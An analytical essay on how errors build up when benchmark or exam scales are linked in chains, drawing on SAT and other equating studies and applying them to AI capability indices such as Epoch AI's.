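Long-running exams have been linked far more times than any AI benchmark series. In *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, Dorans and Haberman (2011) describe the best conditions for an exam programme, in which large, representative samples of a stable population take reliable forms built to nearly identical specifications. Converting scores from one form to the next then changes them very little, but they conclude that the small random variations can still add up over time to a substantial drift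 in the scale. AI benchmarks are closer to the poor conditions they describe, with small, unrepresentative samples and tests built to vague specifications, so the same number of links should cause more drift.

*Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011) uses data from 44 administrations of the SAT, the American college admissions test. It compares the test's operational score conversions with those from a design that linked each new form to just one older form. The single-link conversions were less stable, and they drifted further from the operational ones as the number of equatings grew. Guo and colleagues offer a random walk as the explanation.

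*The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (2012) reports that the reading and mathematics scales drifted by no more than 5 points on average between 2005 and 2010. Random error is a plausible cause of this modest drift, which fits a random walk but does not establish one. The researchers did not observe equating errors directly, and they measured drift against the operational conversions, which may contain errors of their own. A small systematic error at each link would also make the scale drift further over time. The data had a seasonal pattern, which is a reason to doubt that all the steps were independent and alike.

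PISA's link errors do not follow the √k pattern. Between 2015 and 2018, the link error in reading was 3.93 points. If each of the six steps from 2000 to 2018 had an independent error of that size, the total would be 9.6 points, but the OECD reports 4.04. The link error between 2003 and 2018 is larger, at 7.77 points, even though the interval is shorter, and the error between 2009 and 2018 is only 3.52. The OECD estimated each of these figures separately instead of adding up steps. It recalculated countries' averages for the earlier round with the 2018 scaling and compared them with the averages it had originally published. The √k rule applies when two dates can be compared only through every link between them.

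### Short chains against long ones

If all links are equally good and independent, the shortest chain has the smallest error. In their standard textbook on equating, Kolen and Brennan therefore advise exam designers to minimise the number of links between each form and the first.

Wiberg (2025), in *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, tested this advice on the SweSAT, Sweden's college admissions test. Between 40,431 and 74,437 people took each of four forms, and a smaller group at each administration also took the same anchor test, a common set of questions. Wiberg linked the fourth form to the first in four ways: directly, through the second form, through the third, and through the third and then the second. On the real data, all four routes had similar standard errors, which Wiberg attributes to the forms' similar score distributions. The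 shared anchor test may also have helped, because a chance error in one group's anchor scores enters the links on both sides of that group with opposite signs and so tends to cancel.

Wiberg then simulated 39 cases, with 500 repetitions of each, varying factors such as the ability of the groups and the difficulty of the forms. The direct link generally had the smallest standard error and the three-link chain the largest, especially for scores in the middle of the range. The three-link chain also had the largest bias, meaning that its average over the 500 repetitions was furthest from the correct value. The √k rule does not explain this bias, since it covers only errors that average to zero.

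Wiberg recommends the simplest plan that test security allows. However, *A Comparison of Raw‐to‐Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single‐ and Multiple‐Linking* (Liu, Guo and Dorans, 2014) found that equating each new form to two or three old forms gave more stable results than equating it to one.

An older experiment, Gafni and Melamed's *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models* (1990), complicates the advice. They linked a test to itself, which should leave every score unchanged, so any difference was error. They used Israel's university entrance test, which has five subtests, and started with a form that different groups of applicants had taken in April and June 1985. They linked the June results to the April results directly, and then through five chains of three or four links that passed through other forms. They also ran the five chains from the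 April results back to the April results, and repeated everything with three equating methods.

Gafni and Melamed found that the direct link usually had a smaller error than the chains, but they found no clear relationship between a chain's length and its error. One four-link chain was identical to a three-link chain except for an extra form in the middle, yet the longer chain sometimes had the smaller error on subtests including general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

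This is weak evidence against the √k rule. Under the rule, the typical error of a four-link chain is only 15% larger than that of a three-link chain. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the four-link chain will have the smaller error about 45% of the time. Five chains and five subtests are too few to detect such a small difference, particularly since the chains shared some forms and groups of applicants.

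The experiment also shows that errors build up when they share a sign. The overall entrance score combines the five subtests. In one of the chains, the Tucker equating method had negative errors on all five subtests, and these errors added up in the overall score. The other two methods had negative errors on only three of the five, so their errors partly cancelled.

Gafni and Melamed suggest that a longer chain through similar groups of test-takers might sometimes have less error than a shorter chain between dissimilar groups, because equating error depends partly on how different the two groups being linked are. Their data do not confirm this. They found no consistent pattern when they checked whether differences between the last two groups in a chain explained some of their results.

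A chain of precise links can have a smaller error than one imprecise direct link. Two independent links with errors of 2 points each have a combined error of 2.8 points, so they are more precise than any direct link with a larger error. This can happen with AI benchmarks, because two tests of very different difficulty may have only one model that scores between 5% and 95% on both, while a test of intermediate difficulty shares many such models with each. A direct link that rests on one model, with an error of 6 points, is no more precise than a chain of nine independent links with errors of 2 points each.

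## Errors in the size of the unit

The ten-link chain had only shift errors, which means assuming that 10 points meant the same amount of capability on every benchmark. A real link has to establish both the zero point and the size of the unit on the new benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same estimated difficulty, 145.4 points, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 20% to 80% gains about 35 points on this scale if the test is WeirdML and about 13 if it is ARC-AGI. An analyst who knew only the difficulties could match 50% on one test to 50% on the other, but could not convert any other score.

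The inverse formula divides by the slope, so a slope estimate that is 10% too low makes every distance on that benchmark 11% too large. The error then spreads to the next benchmark, because the analyst fits its slope using capability estimates that are already too far apart.

### Conversions along a chain

Exam designers convert a position θ on an old scale into a position θ′ on a new one with

θ′ = Aθ + B

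A converts the unit and B shifts the zero point. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit has this form, with A = 1.8 and B = 32. Battauz (2015), in *equateIRT*, describes several ways to estimate A and B for two exams that share questions. In one, A is the spread of the shared questions' difficulties on the new scale divided by their spread on the old scale, and B makes the average difficulties match. In an AI link, the capabilities of the overlapping models can replace the difficulties.

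Applying a second conversion to the result of the first gives

θ″ = A₂(A₁θ + B₁) + B₂ = A₂A₁θ + A₂B₁ + B₂

Over k links, the combined A is the product A₁A₂…Aₖ. The combined B is the sum of the B terms, each multiplied by the A terms of all later links.

Suppose the first link has A = 1.2 and B = 5 and the second has A = 0.9 and B = 3. A model that scores 10 on the oldest scale then scores 17 on the middle one and 18.3 on the newest. If the analyst overestimates the second A by 10%, the newest score becomes 19.8. The error inflates both the model's original 10 points and the first link's shift of 5.

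In the simulation that supported the √k rule for shifts, Battauz also recorded errors in A. They averaged 6.6% of the true value over one link, 9.6% over two and 11.6% over three. Starting from 6.6%, the √k rule predicts 9.3% over two links and 11.4% over three. The relative error of the combined unit therefore grows as a random walk, like the error in the shift. It does more damage because it multiplies distances that are also getting longer.

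### How well a link fixes the unit

Estimating A amounts to drawing a line through the overlapping models, with their old positions on one axis and their new positions on the other. The relative error of the line's slope is roughly

s/(w√n)

where s is the spread of the models' individual deviations, n is their number and w is the spread of their capabilities. Nine independent models with s = 6 points gave a shift error of 2 points. If their capabilities have a spread of 20 points, the same nine models give a unit error of 10%.

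A spread that wide is hard to get on a steep benchmark. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, scores rise from 5% to 95% over about 28 points of capability. Models distributed evenly over that range have a spread of only 8 points, and nine of them would give a unit error of about 25%. The same calculation gives a unit error of 9% for WeirdML, which covers 74 points. When models are bunched at one level, the zero point can be estimated well even though the unit is almost unknown.

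Exam data give figures of a similar size. In the Italian mathematics exam, Battauz found standard errors of about 15% of A for each of the first form's two direct links, and 39% for three-link routes between the same forms.

The longest measured chains come from TIMSS, an international survey of pupils' mathematics and science. *Testing for differences in chain equating* (Battauz, 2022) used the 2015 mathematics answers of 10,029 American pupils, each of whom took one of 14 booklets. Neighbouring booklets shared between 10 and 15 questions and formed a ring, so booklet 1 could be linked to booklet 8 through seven links in either direction. One route gave A = 1.08 and the other gave A = 0.74. Linking booklet 1 back to itself around the whole ring should have given A = 1 and B = 0, but after 14 links it gave A = 1.49 and B = −1.37.

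The 1.49 had a standard error of 0.25, so on its own it is only borderline evidence of anything beyond chance, but the shift was almost seven standard errors from zero. Battauz's explanation is that the shared questions came at the end of one booklet and the beginning of the next, where pupils found them easier. TIMSS analyses all the booklets together, which can reduce the effect.

A standard error of 17% after 14 links corresponds to a chance error of about 5% per link if the links are independent. Roughly 700 pupils took each booklet, far more than the number of models in any AI link.

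### The growth of the total error

Let each link misjudge the unit by a relative error u, with standard deviation τ, independently of the other links. The scale is fixed at the old end and true progress is s points after each link (s now stands for progress, not for the spread of deviations). The first link's error affects everything measured after it. The measured progress after link j is therefore

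s(1 + u₁)(1 + u₂)…(1 + uⱼ) ≈ s(1 + u₁ + u₂ + … + uⱼ)

The approximation ignores products of two or more errors, which are small when the errors are small. In the total over k links, u₁ appears k times, u₂ appears k − 1 times, and uₖ appears once:

error of the total ≈ s(ku₁ + (k − 1)u₂ + … + uₖ)

Variances of independent terms add, and the squares from 1 to k² sum to k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/6. The standard error of the total is

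sτ√(k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/6)

For a long chain, this error is close to sτk^1.5/√3. It grows faster than progress, which is proportional to k. With τ = 0.1, the ten-link chain gives the following figures.

| Links crossed | True progress | Error from shifts | Error from units | Both together | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 2 | 20 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 18% |
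| 4 | 40 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 17% |
| 7 | 70 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 19% |
| 10 | 100 | 6.3 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 21% |

Unit errors exceed shift errors from the third link on, and by the tenth they are three times as large. Even with the 5% per link from the TIMSS data, unit errors would come to about 10 points after ten links.

With both kinds of error, the share in the last column is lowest at about four links and then rises, whereas with shift errors alone, a longer series always gave a more precise average pace. At 20 links, unit errors alone would reach 54 points out of 200, or 27%.

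Unit errors can also imitate a change of pace. If each coin toss in the earlier example now makes the unit 10% too large or too small, instead of moving the total by 2 points, the measured progress after each link is

11.0, 12.1, 10.9, 12.0, 13.2, 14.5, 13.0, 14.3, 15.8, 14.2

The total is 131 points instead of 100, and progress looks 22% faster in the second half of the series than in the first, although the true rate of progress was constant. Nine links separate the first stretch from the last, so the ratio between them has a typical error of 0.1 × √9, or 30%. Claims that progress has sped up or slowed down depend on such ratios.

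### When the errors are large

The formula is reliable only while τ√k is well below 1. In the ten-link chain, τ√k is 0.32 and the formula is still a good approximation. If the logarithm of each link's factor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the exact standard error of the total is about 20.5 points, while the formula gives 19.6.

With τ = 0.3, τ√k is 0.95, and the formula gives 59 points, but the exact figure is 91. The errors are also lopsided, because a factor can grow without limit but can't fall below zero. The last stretch of the chain, which is really 10 points long, would come out between 1.6 and 64 points in 95% of such chains.

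Unit errors alone cannot make progress look like decline, though a large enough shift error can. The conversion factors along the chain multiply, and each is positive as long as the models tested on both benchmarks tend to do better on one when they do better on the other. As these errors build up in a long chain, estimates of the size of past progress become unreliable before estimates of its direction.

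### The choice of fixed points

The unit is a convention, so an error in it exists only relative to what the scale's builders hold fixed. Ho and colleagues fix WinoGrande, one of the older benchmarks in their data. The Epoch Capabilities Index fixes two much more recent models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI now calculates the index by generating many plausible sets of capabilities instead of a single best one. It then rescales and shifts each set so that those two models get their assigned values. They therefore "have no uncertainty", and the interval for every other model describes its position relative to them. A table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 at 150.00 with no interval and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93 with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6.

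Fixing the two models moves the uncertainty from the gap between them to other distances. In the coin-toss example, the last two stretches measured 30 points in total instead of the true 20. If the analyst sets that gap to exactly 20 and shrinks everything else to match, the recent gap becomes correct, but the first stretch falls from 11 points to 7.3 and the whole series from 131 to 87. The analyst now underestimates past progress instead of overestimating it. The second half still looks 22% faster than the first, because rescaling does not change the ratio of two distances.

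An analyst could even fix the scores of the oldest and newest models. The total progress between them would then have no error by construction, but the analyst would know no more about how much progress there had been.

Shared fixed points can also make indices agree. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a separate index with different benchmarks and human baselines, uses the same fixed values, 130 and 150, to match Epoch AI's scale. The two indices' agreement on the 20-point gap is therefore not evidence about its size.

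Ratios are the best place to look for unit error. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users felt the reverse. They suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, and warn that their estimates for early models rest on sparse data. If, for example, three links separated the two steps, τ = 0.1 would give the ratio an error of about 17%, and 1.6 would be hard to explain by chance. With τ = 0.2, the error would be 35%, and the two steps could well have been equal.

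Using two recent models as the fixed points suits people who mainly compare recent models. As the frontier moves further beyond GPT-5, these two models will become dated, and uncertainty about the size of the unit will increasingly affect the newest scores. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two points as it adds models and benchmarks.

### Whether equal intervals mean equal progress

All of this assumes that a link can get the unit right or wrong, but a capability scale has no natural unit. That alone is harmless, as it is for degrees Celsius. The more serious objection is that a rise from 100 to 110 may not represent as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch AI says that, in theory, the two should be equally impressive.

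Moses explains the distinction between interval and ordinal scales, which goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens in 1946. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so only linear transformations of the form Aθ + B are permissible. An ordinal scale records only order, so any transformation that preserves the order is permissible.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measures of AI progress, argues that capability indices are closer to the second kind. Its main point is that the intervals come from the S-shaped curve the analyst assumed. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability, and a rise from 88% to 95% as almost one unit. If a straight line is used instead, scaled so that the first rise is still one unit, the second is only 0.3 units. Both shapes fitted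 the benchmark scores about equally well, so the data do not show which set of intervals is right.

According to the essay, changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Scores on Epoch AI's index correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. Ranks would make a poor scale, however, because a developer could add a hundred ranks by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.

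A more damaging problem is that the method assumes every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. The conversion θ′ = Aθ + B depends on this assumption. If one benchmark's curve is lopsided and another's is not, the relation between their scales is nonlinear, and no value of A is correct. Without the assumption, according to the essay, only the order of the models can be recovered.

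Differences in slope cause trouble even when the curves share a shape. At 140 points a model should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is the harder test. At 150 points the expected scores are 59% and 72%, so WeirdML is harder. The same ten points multiply the odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI. Moses notes that such crossing curves make interval claims harder to defend than in models where every question has the same slope. CAISI's scale avoids this problem because it has no separate slopes. According to the essay, however, such a scale would measure the odds of answering test questions correctly, which need not be proportional to the ability behind the answers.

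METR's Time Horizon shows how the apparent size of an improvement depends on the choice of scale. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the index at its launch corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in minutes. The essay cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. That upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress in AI combined, but the same gain is only about 1.3 doublings.

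Psychologists have faced this difficulty for a century. Moses quotes Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who devised an early intelligence test, conceding that their scale was a classification but treating it as a measure "for the necessities of practice". Lord and Novick similarly argued in 1968 that the only meaningful test of such a scale is its usefulness.

The earlier calculations are still useful despite this objection, because they estimate how far the result would move if another team rebuilt the series with new overlapping models, the same formula and the same fixed points. Using more and better-spread models reduces that error, but it does not show that 10 points in 2020 represented as much progress as 10 points in 2026. That depends on the formula and on what the reader means by progress.

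Several useful conclusions depend only on the order of models on the capability scale. One is that a newer model is more capable than an older one, provided that the gap is large compared with the shift error. Another is the date when a later model first matched an earlier one. If a second developer reaches the level of a rival's model 14 months after its release, the lag is 14 months on any scale that keeps the order, because the lag is measured in calendar time. Errors in the size of the unit also leave predicted benchmark scores unchanged within the range of the data, since an analyst who stretches the capability scale unevenly can adjust the curves that convert capability into scores to match.

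Errors in the size of the unit invalidate rates of progress in points, forecasts of future scores, and claims that one advance was twice as large as another. Estimates of acceleration are the most vulnerable. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Random unit errors of 10% per link would rarely produce such a ratio over a few links. But the essay points out that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the newer models are strongest. If the meaning of capability on the scale shifted towards those skills, part of the acceleration could come from the scale itself. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks may just separate models more sharply, which the fitted slopes would already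 account for.

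## Errors that push the same way at every link

Most of the link errors so far could fall in either direction, so some of them cancelled over a long chain. A systematic error does not cancel. If every link is too large by the same amount b, the total over k links is too large by kb. Random errors with a standard deviation of σ still add up to only σ√k, so the bias becomes the larger of the two when kb > σ√k, which is the same as

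k > (σ/b)²

If each link in the ten-link chain has a bias of 1 point on top of its random error of 2 points, the accumulated bias equals the accumulated random error at the fourth link, at 4 points each. By the tenth link, the bias is 10 points and the random error is about 6.3.

| Links crossed | True progress | Bias | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
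| 2 | 20 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 70 | 7 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 11.8 |

A weaker bias takes more links to exceed the accumulated random error. At 0.5 points per link, it would take more than 16. A series from 2019 to 2026 has about four links, so a bias would exceed the accumulated random error only if the bias per link were more than half the random error of one link.

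With random shift errors alone, a longer chain gave a more precise average pace. But if every link also has a bias of 1 point, the measured pace settles at 11 points per link instead of 10, and lengthening the chain doesn't correct it.

Adding overlapping models of the same sort does not reduce the bias either. Going from 9 to 36 models per link halves the random error over ten links, from 6.3 points to 3.2, but the bias is still 10 points. The extra models also make the published margin of error more misleading. A 95% interval calculated from the random error alone will contain the true total in about 65% of chains with 9 models per link, but in only about 11% of chains with 36.

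The error from a bias in the unit grows even faster. If each link stretches the unit by 2%, the first stretch of the chain measures 10.2 points and the tenth measures 12.2, for a total of about 112 instead of 100. For small biases, the excess is proportional to k(k + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a long chain roughly quadruples it. Steady progress also appears to accelerate, by about 20% between the first stretch and the last.

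### Giving an old exam again

Comparing different routes through the same data can miss a bias completely. Battauz lists studies that looked for drift by linking a form to itself in a circle, and others that compared two parallel chains. Suppose every link from an older form to a newer one is 1 point too large. A circle of five links forward in time and five links back gains 5 points and then loses them, so it shows no drift. Two parallel chains of ten links forward both end 10 points too high, so comparing them shows no difference.

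A better check is to give an old form again, alongside a new one, to comparable groups. Each form of the SAT has a table that converts raw scores into reported scores between 200 and 800. Suppose a raw score of 40 on an old form originally earned a reported score of 520. Years later, a 40 on the old form falls at the same percentile as a 42 on the new form, and the new form's table converts 42 into 525. The same performance now earns 5 more points, so the scale has drifted upwards.

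The new form's table came through the whole chain of equatings, while the fresh comparison uses a single link. The 5-point difference therefore includes the chain's accumulated error, both random and systematic, plus the error of one direct equating. The check assumes that the old questions still work as they did, so a question like NAEP's on acid rain, which became easier because of news coverage, would distort it.

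### Drift in the SAT

Researchers have checked the SAT in this or similar ways since the 1960s. *The Stability of the SAT-Verbal Score Scale* (Stewart, 1966) found that the verbal scale was highly stable from 1953 to 1963. But a candidate who scored about 500 in 1963 might have been only as able as one who scored 465 to 480 in 1948, so Stewart inferred that the scale had shifted by 20 to 35 points between 1948 and 1953.

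A famous fall in SAT scores began in the next decade. Modu and Stern (1975), in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, used the SAT's own equating procedures to link forms from 1963 and 1966 directly to a form from 1973. The SAT had reached the 1973 form through several equatings. With the direct links, the candidates of December 1973 would have scored an average of 14 points lower in verbal and 17 points lower in mathematics.

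The upward drift therefore hid part of the decline. Between the school years 1963–64 and 1973–74, the average verbal score fell from 475 to 440 and the average mathematics score from 498 to 478. Correcting for the drift would increase the verbal decline from 35 points to roughly 49, and the mathematics decline from 20 points to roughly 37. In mathematics, the accumulated error was nearly as large as the reported decline.

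Other evidence suggests that the decline was more than an artefact of the scale. *Changes in the Verbal Abilities of High School Seniors, College Entrants* (1977) used directly comparable reading data from 1960 and 1972 and found that the average for high school seniors had fallen. Changes in who took the SAT lowered its averages too. Turnbull (1985), in *Student Change, Program Change*, says this explained the fall of the 1960s fairly well, as more teenagers with weaker skills stayed in school and took the test. Researchers found no comparable change to explain the later part of the fall.

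Modu and Stern could not explain from their data why the scale had drifted. One possible cause is a steady change in the group of test-takers. A link estimated on one population may not hold for another, so a population that keeps changing in the same direction could push several links the same way. This is still a concern for exam programmes. The Center for Assessment's *ACT Score Drop Investigation Report* (2021), on the SAT's main rival, describes the stability of the ACT scale under a changing population as its main technical concern. It recommends more direct tests of whether the ACT's links hold across populations.

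In *A Scale Drift Study*, Liu, Curley and Low (2009) measured how far the SAT scales drifted between 1994 and 2001. In 2005 they gave a 1994 form and a 2001 form to SAT candidates, equated the two directly, and compared the result with the original conversion. The verbal scale had drifted upwards and the mathematics scale downwards by a similar amount. This is evidence against a cause that would have moved both scales in the same direction, but it is consistent with either random error or a separate bias in each section.

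*Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions* (Haberman, Guo and colleagues, 2008) covered roughly the same period and found that the SAT's conversions from April 1995 to December 2003 were very stable, except at extreme scores. This doesn't rule out the drift that Liu and colleagues measured, since a bias too small to see in any one conversion adds up over many. Haberman and colleagues also found that average scores rose slightly, and more in mathematics than in the verbal section. If the drift applies to those averages, the true difference between the two gains was larger than the reported one.

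*The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* measured score drift from 2005 to 2010 by giving a 2005 form alongside a 2010 form. The reading and mathematics scales both drifted upwards by up to 5 points, which random error could explain. The writing scale drifted upwards by 11 points on average, and the researchers suspected a cause other than random equating error.

If a constant bias caused the 11-point drift, another five years would add about 11 more points. If a random walk caused it, the expected further drift would be zero, although the uncertainty would keep growing. A single measurement cannot distinguish the two, and repeated checks help only slowly. In all four periods where checks found drift in the verbal or reading scale, the drift was upward (1948–1953, 1963–1973, 1994–2001 and 2005–2010), while mathematics drifted up, then down, then up. Four coin tosses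 all land the same way one time in eight, so the verbal and reading pattern is at most a hint of bias.

K Suresh and Rawat (2026), in *Artificial Test-Takers as Transformed Controls*, gave GPT-4 mathematics questions from SATs of 2007 to 2023. They used the same model and settings throughout, so they attributed changes in its results to the questions. They estimated that the test had become easier by 0.21 standard deviations relative to 2012, and that students' performance, adjusted for this, fell by 34 points between 2012 and 2023.

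The adjustment is open to doubt. The SAT's conversion tables are supposed to compensate for easier forms, so an easier test implies scale drift only if the tables failed to compensate fully. The questions that are easy for GPT-4 may also differ from those that are easy for students. If the test moved towards questions that suit a language model, GPT-4's results would improve even if the test had not become easier for students.

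### When drift changes a decision

The harm from drift depends on what people use the scores for. Puhan (2007), in *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores*, compared parallel equating chains and examined a single long chain for three tests with a pass mark. The conversions differed somewhat, but this changed few candidates' pass or fail results.

This is expected, because a small drift affects only people close to the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points and the pass mark is at the average, a drift of 5 points changes the result for about 2% of candidates. If the pass mark is 150 points below the average, the same drift changes the result for fewer than 1%. Puhan warns that a new pass mark could give a different answer, and that tests without a pass mark need stability over most of the scale. Comparing parallel chains would also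 have missed any bias the chains shared.

Drift distorts trends because it enters every comparison between distant dates. It can also distort estimates of when AI reached a fixed threshold. Suppose an analyst sets a threshold 100 points above the start of the ten-link chain. With an upward bias of 1 point per link, measured progress reaches it after 9.1 links instead of 10. At 1.8 years per link, the analyst would date the achievement about 1.6 years too early.

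### Which way AI links are likely to err

A bias in an AI series depends on how models' unusual strengths change over the life of a benchmark. Let O be an old model tested on benchmark A, M an overlapping model tested on A and B, and N a new model tested on B. Call the amount by which a model's score on a test overstates its capability its *boost* on that test, which is negative if the score understates it. M's true capability cancels out of the comparison, and the estimated gap between N and O is

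true gap + (M's boost on A − O's boost on A) + (N's boost on B − M's boost on B)

If every model gets the same boost on a benchmark, the estimated gap between models at the two ends of the chain doesn't change. The estimate is too large if the models that link the benchmark to the next one get a larger boost on it than the models that link it to the previous one.

Training towards established tests probably has this effect, since developers have had more time to prepare for a benchmark when it is nearly saturated than when it was new. If boosts rise by 1 point over the life of each benchmark, every link overstates progress by 1 point. Ho and colleagues limit the problem by excluding models that developers have heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many specialised agent systems for the coding test SWE-Bench Verified. But general models can still receive training that resembles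 a popular test.

Testing only successful models can push either way, depending on which test they succeeded on. If evaluators run a new benchmark only on models that did well on the old one, some of those models will have done well partly through luck or an unusual strength on the old test, and will do relatively worse on the new one. The new benchmark then looks too hard, and later models are rated too high. For example, suppose the models' true capabilities have a spread of 8 points and their boosts on each test have a spread of 4.2, which gives about the 6-point spread in the gap between tests used earlier. The models that take benchmark B then have an average boost on benchmark A of 1.6 points if they are the top half on A, and about 3.4 if they are the top tenth.

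Selective reporting of scores on the new benchmark has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of a strict filter. That example assumed that later models had no boost on B. If developers select the later scores equally strictly, the error disappears.

Both kinds of selection could affect the data that Ho and colleagues used. They concentrated on highly cited models, and a little over half of their models are notable by Epoch AI's criteria. A model can qualify as notable by achieving a state-of-the-art result, typically on a recognised benchmark. They also kept the highest score when a model had been evaluated under several settings, and the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. If scores vary by 2 points between settings, the best of three is about 1.7 points above the average. This would make a new benchmark look too hard if the overlapping models had three scores on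 the old test and one on the new, and too easy if the numbers were reversed.

Benchmark designers introduce another upward bias when they choose tests because current models fail them. Some of those tests are hard in general, while others hit a weakness that current models share. Suppose the true difficulties of many candidate tests have a spread of 6 points, and the models' shared strengths and weaknesses on them have a spread of 3. If designers keep the half that look harder, current models will do an average of 1.1 points worse on those tests than their capability warrants. The measured gain for later models that lack the weakness will then be 1.1 points too large. If later models still have the weakness, there is no error.

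Ho and colleagues took their data from Epoch AI's collection, which is weighted toward benchmarks that are not yet saturated. A series that has to measure newer models almost has to use such benchmarks, so this selection is likely to recur at every link.

Changes in the kind of model being tested could also bias the links, as changes in who takes the SAT might. All the models that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If most of the data linking a mathematics test to other tests comes from earlier models, and reasoning models are better at mathematics than their overall capability implies, the link will make the later models' estimated capability too high. A link to a test where reasoning helps less would make it too low.

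More of these biases push upwards than downwards, so a long series probably overstates progress more often than it understates it. This is only a guess, because arguments about a bias's direction don't establish its size. Selective reporting, which pushes downwards, may be larger than the others.

### A test for targeted benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tried to measure part of this. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading AI developers had published a score on it. FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified met this definition, while WeirdML did not. They then compared two estimates of the same models' capabilities, one from each group of benchmarks.

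The benchmarks outside the optimised group were mostly newer and harder, so Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. This left 9 optimised benchmarks, which they compared with the 10 others that covered the most models. The two estimates also needed a common zero and unit, so both fits included the same benchmark as a fixed point, and they repeated the comparison with different benchmarks as the fixed point.

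On average, the models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised group. Ho and colleagues equate this with a sixth of a year of progress, though at their average rate of 0.55 units a year it would be slightly over a fifth. To see whether chance could produce such a difference, they divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each fixed point. The p-values, or the shares of random divisions that produced a difference at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The test therefore gave no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores selectively.

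The test was also too imprecise to rule out a sizable bias. If it counted differences in both directions, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10 units, and if it counted only one direction, the standard error was larger. The test would therefore miss a true difference of 0.12 more than three times out of four. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.32, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a difference equal to more than half a year of progress.

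The definition of an optimised benchmark probably shrinks the measured difference further, because misclassified benchmarks make the two groups more alike. Developers may publish a score on a test they didn't train for, and training on similar problems could raise scores on benchmarks that no developer mentions.

A more basic limitation is that the test can detect only boosts that differ between models. The scoring formula depends only on C − D, so if training gives every model the same boost on the optimised benchmarks, the fit can account for the higher scores by making those benchmarks easier and leave every model's capability where the fixed point puts it. Equal boosts are harmless in a chain, as the formula for the gap shows. The harmful boosts are those that grow as a benchmark ages, and the test did not measure growth over time. The test could also miss a boost that rises steadily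 with capability, because the fit could account for the rise by making the optimised benchmarks' slopes steeper.

### Why one clean check does not limit the total

Suppose every link did have a bias of 0.12 units. Over the four links between 2019 and 2026, the total would be 0.48 units, or over ten months of progress. At the upper end of the interval, 0.32 units per link, the total would be nearly 1.3 units, or more than two years. Uncertainty about the total bias grows in proportion to the number of links, rather than its square root, because the same unknown amount enters at every link. A difference too small to detect in one comparison can therefore become large over a chain.

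Likewise, if researchers checked one link of the ten-link chain against a perfect reference and found no error, the random error of 2 points would still allow a bias of almost 4 points in either direction, or nearly 40 points over ten links. To show that the total bias is within 5 points of zero, they would have to know the bias per link to within 0.5 points, which would take more than 60 such checks. A single direct comparison between the two ends of the chain, such as giving an old exam again, would measure the total accumulated error to within about 4 points if it had the same random error of 2 points.

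Even a precise measurement from one period may not apply to another. Ho and colleagues could not have extended their test to older benchmarks, because developers had published scores on nearly all of them. Of the benchmarks they list as released before 2024, only CommonSenseQA 2 falls outside the optimised group. Training practices and score reporting may also have differed in those years. The SAT's verbal scale was stable for a decade, but it had probably shifted just before then, and it drifted just after.

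## How extra links and fixed points limit the drift

A chain gives only one route from its oldest benchmark to its newest, so an error in any link stays in every comparison that crosses that link. A second route gives another estimate of the gap between the same two benchmarks, and combining the two estimates reduces the error.

### Variances behave like electrical resistances

Suppose two independent routes estimate the gap between the same two benchmarks, and their errors have variances V₁ and V₂. An analyst who gives the first estimate a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w gets a combined variance of

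w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂

This is smallest when w = V₂/(V₁ + V₂), which gives the more precise route the larger weight. The combined variance is then

V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂)

The same formula gives the combined resistance of two electrical resistors in parallel. The resistances of resistors in series add, as the variances of independent links do along a chain. An analyst can therefore treat a network of links as a circuit in which each link is a resistor whose resistance equals the link's variance. The variance of a comparison between two benchmarks is then the resistance between the corresponding two points in the circuit.

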